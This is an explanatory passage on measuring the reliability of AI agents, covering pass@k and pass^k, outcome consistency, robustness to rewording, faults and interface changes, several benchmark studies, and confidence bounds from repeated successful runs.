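| Agent | Average | Any of 3 | All 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
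| Plain agent | 38.50% | 46.52% | 27.81% |
| Agent that writes and reuses skills | 33.15% | 40.64% | 26.74% |

The plain agent leads by 5 points in average success rate and by 6 points when one success in three runs is enough. When all three runs have to pass, it leads by only 1 point, or two tasks, which is too small a difference to rank the two agents on consistency.

Training can also change the measures by different amounts. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks outside the 507 to train Qwen3.8-27B, the Qwen model whose booking results improved in the previous section. Its average on all 507 rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant change in pass@5 or pass@20, but their estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

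The way the team chose the training tasks may partly explain this result. They first tested the original model and kept the tasks it seemed to pass between 8% and 90% of the time. That left out the tasks it almost never solved, so the training gave it little chance to learn them.

According to *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning can lower pass@k while raising pass@1, because the model sticks to its best approach and stops trying unlikely ones that occasionally work. The guide advises developers to report pass@1 for claims about deployment and pass@k for claims about capability, and not to switch between them without saying so. A developer who trains a model for consistency and then quotes pass@64 isn't reporting what its users want to know.

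### Rare errors count for more as k grows

pass^k and pass@k both magnify occasional mistakes in the evaluation itself. Suppose a perfect agent loses 1% of its runs to server failures, and the evaluator counts those as fails. Its average is 99%, but its pass^20 is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A verifier that rejects 5% of correct runs at random would leave it with a pass^20 of 36%.

False positives from the verifier can inflate pass@k. If an agent can't do a task but the verifier passes 2% of its failed runs at random, the chance that at least one of 20 runs passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so about a third of such tasks would count as solved.

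Li and colleagues count system errors as failed runs, so server problems may have kept some tasks from passing all 20 runs. They reduced this risk by retrying requests up to five times after certain server errors. Their database comparison rules out random marking errors on most tasks. An evaluator who uses a language model judge should measure how often the judge's verdict changes on identical input before reporting pass^k for a large k.

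### Choosing k and publishing the counts

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the average, pass@k and pass^k together, each with a margin of error. This is sensible for a general benchmark, whose readers have different uses in mind. But scores computed with different values of k are not comparable, and a developer can make nearly any agent look better on pass@k, or worse on pass^k, by raising k.

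How the agent will be used should therefore determine k. If a programmer will review three candidate repairs, pass@3 is informative and pass@64 is not. The choice is more arbitrary for pass^k, because a shop may receive the same request thousands of times. With a value such as 5 or 10, well below the number of runs, tasks with a few failed runs can still contribute to the unbiased estimate.

Publishing the number of passes for each task settles most of these questions, because readers can compute any of the measures for any k up to the number of runs and see which tasks the agent completes reliably.

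## Whether repeated success shows robustness

Suppose the agent handles Dana's kettle order correctly in all 20 runs. It is consistent on this task, because it gets the same outcome when the evaluator repeats the task under the same conditions. But it may not be robust, which would mean keeping up its success rate when the wording, the tools or the environment change. For example, a customer may type "pls cancel the kettle thing", the shop may rename a database field, or the refund tool may time out. Twenty runs from the same starting point may include no such changes, and how many they include depends mostly on the simulated user.

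### The variation a simulated user adds

Yao and colleagues describe pass^k as a measure of both consistency and robustness, an argument that rests on the simulated user. In τ-bench, the customer's instructions and the database are the same in every run of a task, but the model that plays the customer runs at temperature 1.0, so its messages vary. Mei Davis may bring up the water bottle first in one run and the office chair first in another. An agent that passes all eight runs has therefore handled eight conversations with the same meaning but different wording and order.

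This argument is fair for conversational tasks, but it doesn't apply to GAIA, where every run starts from the same question and no customer replies. Thinkingbox-Bench lies in between. Its opening request never varies, so an agent that needs no further information receives the same words in all 20 runs.

Simulated customers also vary less than real ones. Mei's instructions describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief", so repeating her task never tests the agent with a cheerful or long-winded customer. In Thinkingbox-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini plays every customer and sends at most ten follow-up messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their cooperative simulator leaves out customers who misremember details, change their minds or become difficult.

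### What repetition leaves out

Suppose an agent always understands the wording that nine out of ten customers use, but always misreads the order date in the format that the tenth uses. If the benchmark uses the common wording, the agent's pass^20 on this task is 100%, and even a thousand runs would not reveal the problem. With real customers, its success rate is 90%, and the chance that it serves 20 of them in a row correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

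Repeated success with one version of a tool or website may not carry over to another. Ishmam and Marino compared agents across TimeWarp's six site designs. They found that agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to design changes, and that agents reading the page as text became brittle after training on a single version. Training on recordings from several versions, along with a stronger agent's planning and memory notes, raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. All the agents tested were open-source, so the leading commercial models may cope better.

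### Fifteen models under changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency and robustness separately. Their analysis of constraint violations, described earlier, was one part of this study. The 15 models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Each attempted GAIA's 165 public questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults, with one scaffold per benchmark and at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The team tested four conditions:

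- **Repetition.** The agent attempts each task five times with nothing changed.
- **Wording.** GPT-4o writes five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated user keeps up the style for the whole conversation.
- **Faults.** The software injects a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. Most are timeouts, server errors or rate limits, which are refusals because of too many requests.
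- **Interfaces.** The software renames fields and parameters and changes formats. A flight record that used to contain `flight_number` and a departure time of "14:00:00" now contains `flightNumber` and "2:00 PM". On GAIA, it also reformats the search results and parts of the question.

The repeated runs give a score for outcome consistency. A single run of a task with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

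$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = 1-4p+4p^2 = (2p-1)^2$$

The team inserts the observed share of passes for p and averages the result over all tasks. With five runs, a task can score only three values:

| Passes in 5 runs | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Five failures score as high on outcome consistency as five passes, so it has to be read alongside the success rate. In the notation of the section on single runs, outcome consistency is 1 − 4q, so the agent in the 500-task example, with q = 0.10, would score 0.6.

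Measuring consistency over five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task should score 0 for consistency, but its results will sometimes be 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance, and its expected score is 0.20.

For robustness, the team divides the success rate under changed conditions by the success rate under the original ones and caps the result at 1:

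$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under changed conditions}}{\text{success rate under original conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

Each agent gets one such ratio for paraphrases, one for faults and one for interfaces. If its success rate falls from 80% to 72%, the ratio is 0.9. Because the ratio compares averages, it can miss changes in results on individual tasks. If a new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1.

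### How the models did

Most models withstood the faults and the interface changes, with ratios close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. They differed much more in their sensitivity to paraphrases. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench when the customer's style changed, but several models dropped sharply on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the agent has. An airline customer's request leads to one of a few tool calls however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to a different web search, and the error grows from there. The τ-bench result partly supports Yao and colleagues. If typos and slang hardly affect leading models in customer service, repeated runs with an ordinary simulated user miss little of the effect of wording there.

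Some of the drop on GAIA may come from paraphrases that changed more than the wording. The team told GPT-4o to preserve all the information in a question, but the only filter they describe removes formatting debris and very short texts. In the published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names Paris, which makes the question easier. A paraphrase could also make a question harder, for instance by omitting an instruction about the format of the answer. GAIA's exact-match scoring would then reject a correct answer, and the ratio would count this as sensitivity to wording.

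The fault test was also milder than a probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees the fault only if all three retries fail:

$$0.2\times 0.7\times 0.5\times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

At that rate, an agent that makes ten tool calls has about a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault. The high ratios therefore show that agents cope with occasional faults, but not that they could cope with an hour of frequent faults at the shop's payment provider.

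### Reliability rose less than accuracy

The study's main result concerns an overall reliability score, which is the average of robustness, consistency and predictability. Robustness is the mean of the three ratios. Consistency combines outcome consistency with how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run. To measure predictability, after each run the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. An agent that is 90% confident and fails has a squared gap of 0.81 for that run.

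Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, though on τ-bench they were still overconfident, and most models' confidence gave almost no indication of which runs had failed.

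The score's design explains part of the slow rise. Two of the three robustness ratios were already close to 1 and had little room to improve. The score also falls when an agent reaches the same correct result by different routes, which matters to an auditor but not to Dana. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave out this component. The low outcome consistency is stronger evidence of a practical problem, because it concerns whether the task gets done.

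Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models know more ways to attempt a task, so their runs vary more. A simpler explanation for some cases is that the models fail often, because repeated failure also counts as consistent. An agent that passes each task 10% of the time has an outcome consistency of 0.64, while one that passes each task 60% of the time has 0.04. The team gives a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

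### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold could change the results. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The interface changes did not include a restructured database, a new tool version or a shifting document layout, all of which happen in real systems.

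They also argue that reliability needs its own measurement, against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks and expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Until agents always succeed, those with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictable their failures are.

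The reply is convincing for today's harder benchmarks, but it becomes less convincing for consistency as accuracy rises. At a success rate of 60%, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 95%, it must be at least 0.81, so measuring it separately adds less information. But even a perfect success rate doesn't guarantee a minimum level of robustness, because an agent could pass every task in a benchmark's original wording and fail them all in another.

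### Rewording and faults together

Gupta's ReliabilityBench combines the two kinds of stress. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each rewording of a task must leave the correct final state unchanged, so the same state-based check can score every version. Light rewording swaps in synonyms, reorders the conditions or changes the date format. Medium rewording also adds irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request.

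Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reflects on its failures. Every combination of task, wording and fault level got two runs. For Gemini, the results were as follows:

| Condition | Runs passed |
| --- | --- |
| Original wording | 96.9% |
| Medium rewording | 88.1% |
| Medium rewording with faults | 84.0% |

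The direction agrees with the GAIA results, but the study is small and its models are old. The first two figures match 155 and 141 passes in 160 runs. Each task accounts for eight runs, so two tasks that the agents could no longer do would be enough to explain the whole drop.

Faults alone did little damage. In a separate test with the original wording, agents passed 96.25% of runs with a mixture of faults, although the software was set to disrupt about one tool call in six. Rate limits did the most harm (93.75% passed) and timeouts the least (98.75%), a difference of four runs out of the 80 in each condition. Some agents gave up at a rate limit when they could have waited and tried again. The automatic retries in the Princeton study would mostly have hidden this weakness.

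Based on these results, Gupta advises developers to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to score 70 to 80% in production. The tables don't support a rule that specific. The largest measured drop was 13 points, on simulated tasks and under stresses that the author chose, and production conditions may be easier or harder.

### Small changes on a desktop

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. They ran each task three times in the same environment, then twice more in environments with cosmetic differences that did not affect the task. They compared the first three runs with a second set made up of the first run and the two later ones. "All 3" is the share of tasks an agent passed in all three runs of a set.

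| Agent | Average, same environment | Average, with changes | All 3, same environment | All 3, with changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Claude's average score fell by less than 3 points, but the share of tasks it passed in all three runs fell by 5.5 points. One of the three runs in the second set still used the original environment. If that run's score was typical for the original environment, the two altered runs averaged about 66%, a robustness ratio of 0.94.

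To see whether such a drop could be chance, the team compared the two settings task by task with McNemar's test. Let b be the number of tasks that passed all three runs only with the changes, and c the number that did so only without them. Tasks with the same result in both settings drop out, and the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A statistic above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If an agent gained 10 tasks and lost 30, the statistic would be 400/40 = 10, which is clear evidence of harm. If it gained 190 and lost 210, the net loss would still be 20 tasks, but the statistic would be only 1. Claude's net loss of 20 tasks was statistically significant, but GPT-5's net loss of 10 and Kimi's of 1 were not. Counting gained and lost tasks separately also shows changes that cancel out in a ratio of averages.

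Another experiment suggests that ordinary repetition includes some variation in the environment. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller open models by setting the temperature to 0 and using software whose output doesn't depend on batch size. Results still varied between runs. One Qwen model passed 29.3% of runs but passed only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. If the agent was deterministic, small differences in the desktop, such as how quickly a window opened, must have changed the outcome. Repeating a desktop task therefore tests robustness a little, but the evaluator doesn't control which differences occur and may not know about them.

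Clearer instructions had a larger effect than cosmetic changes. The team rewrote the tasks to state what the evaluation script would check, without giving away the solution. The share of tasks passed three times rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. These rewrites add information, so unlike the paraphrases, they don't measure sensitivity to wording. They show that an agent can look inconsistent because the task is vague. Dana's request to cancel "my order" is also vague, but there the agent can ask which order.

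The newest model in these three robustness studies is from May 2026. Li and colleagues ran later models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 20 times on each task, but they did not vary the opening request, alter the tools or inject faults. Their results show how consistent these models are on Thinkingbox-Bench, but not whether they are still vulnerable to rewording.

### What a perfect record permits

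Even for the exact conditions of the test, 20 passes in 20 runs put the 95% lower limit for the success rate at only 86%, as noted earlier. The same calculation works for any number of runs. If an agent fails a task with probability f, the chance that it passes n independent runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

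For 20 runs, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The bound shrinks slowly as runs accumulate:

| Runs, all passed | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is good from about 20 runs upward. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs, or 299 by the exact calculation. If one run fails, the evaluator needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim. Running all 507 tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench 299 times each would take 151,593 runs per model, 15 times as many as Li and colleagues carried out. These figures assume independent runs and a verifier that makes no mistakes.

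An evaluator can learn more from the same number of runs by varying the conditions. Suppose Dana's shop draws a real cancellation request at random from its collection for each of 299 runs and changes the order details to match. If all the runs pass, the shop can rule out a failure rate above 1% across that mixture of requests. Repeating one request 299 times would support that claim only for that request. Random draws can still miss a rare problem. If one customer in 200 uses a wording that always fails, 299 draws have a 22% chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of missing it. Known risks, such as a rate limit on the refund tool, therefore need their own tests.

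Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the rules of traditional reliability engineering to AI. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. After a change to the model, prompt, policy or tools, the developer has to retest whatever the change affects.

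Rabanser and colleagues doubt that developers can meet this standard for agents yet. An agent on the open web may encounter pages and requests that nobody listed in advance, and researchers don't agree on whether a correct result counts as a failure when the steps that led to it were unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues would start by measuring what they can and develop the formal definitions alongside. That is sensible for a general web assistant, but a shop whose agent has a written policy and a few tools can more easily state its operating conditions. If the shop replaces the refund tool, it can rerun the refund tasks before the agent handles another customer.
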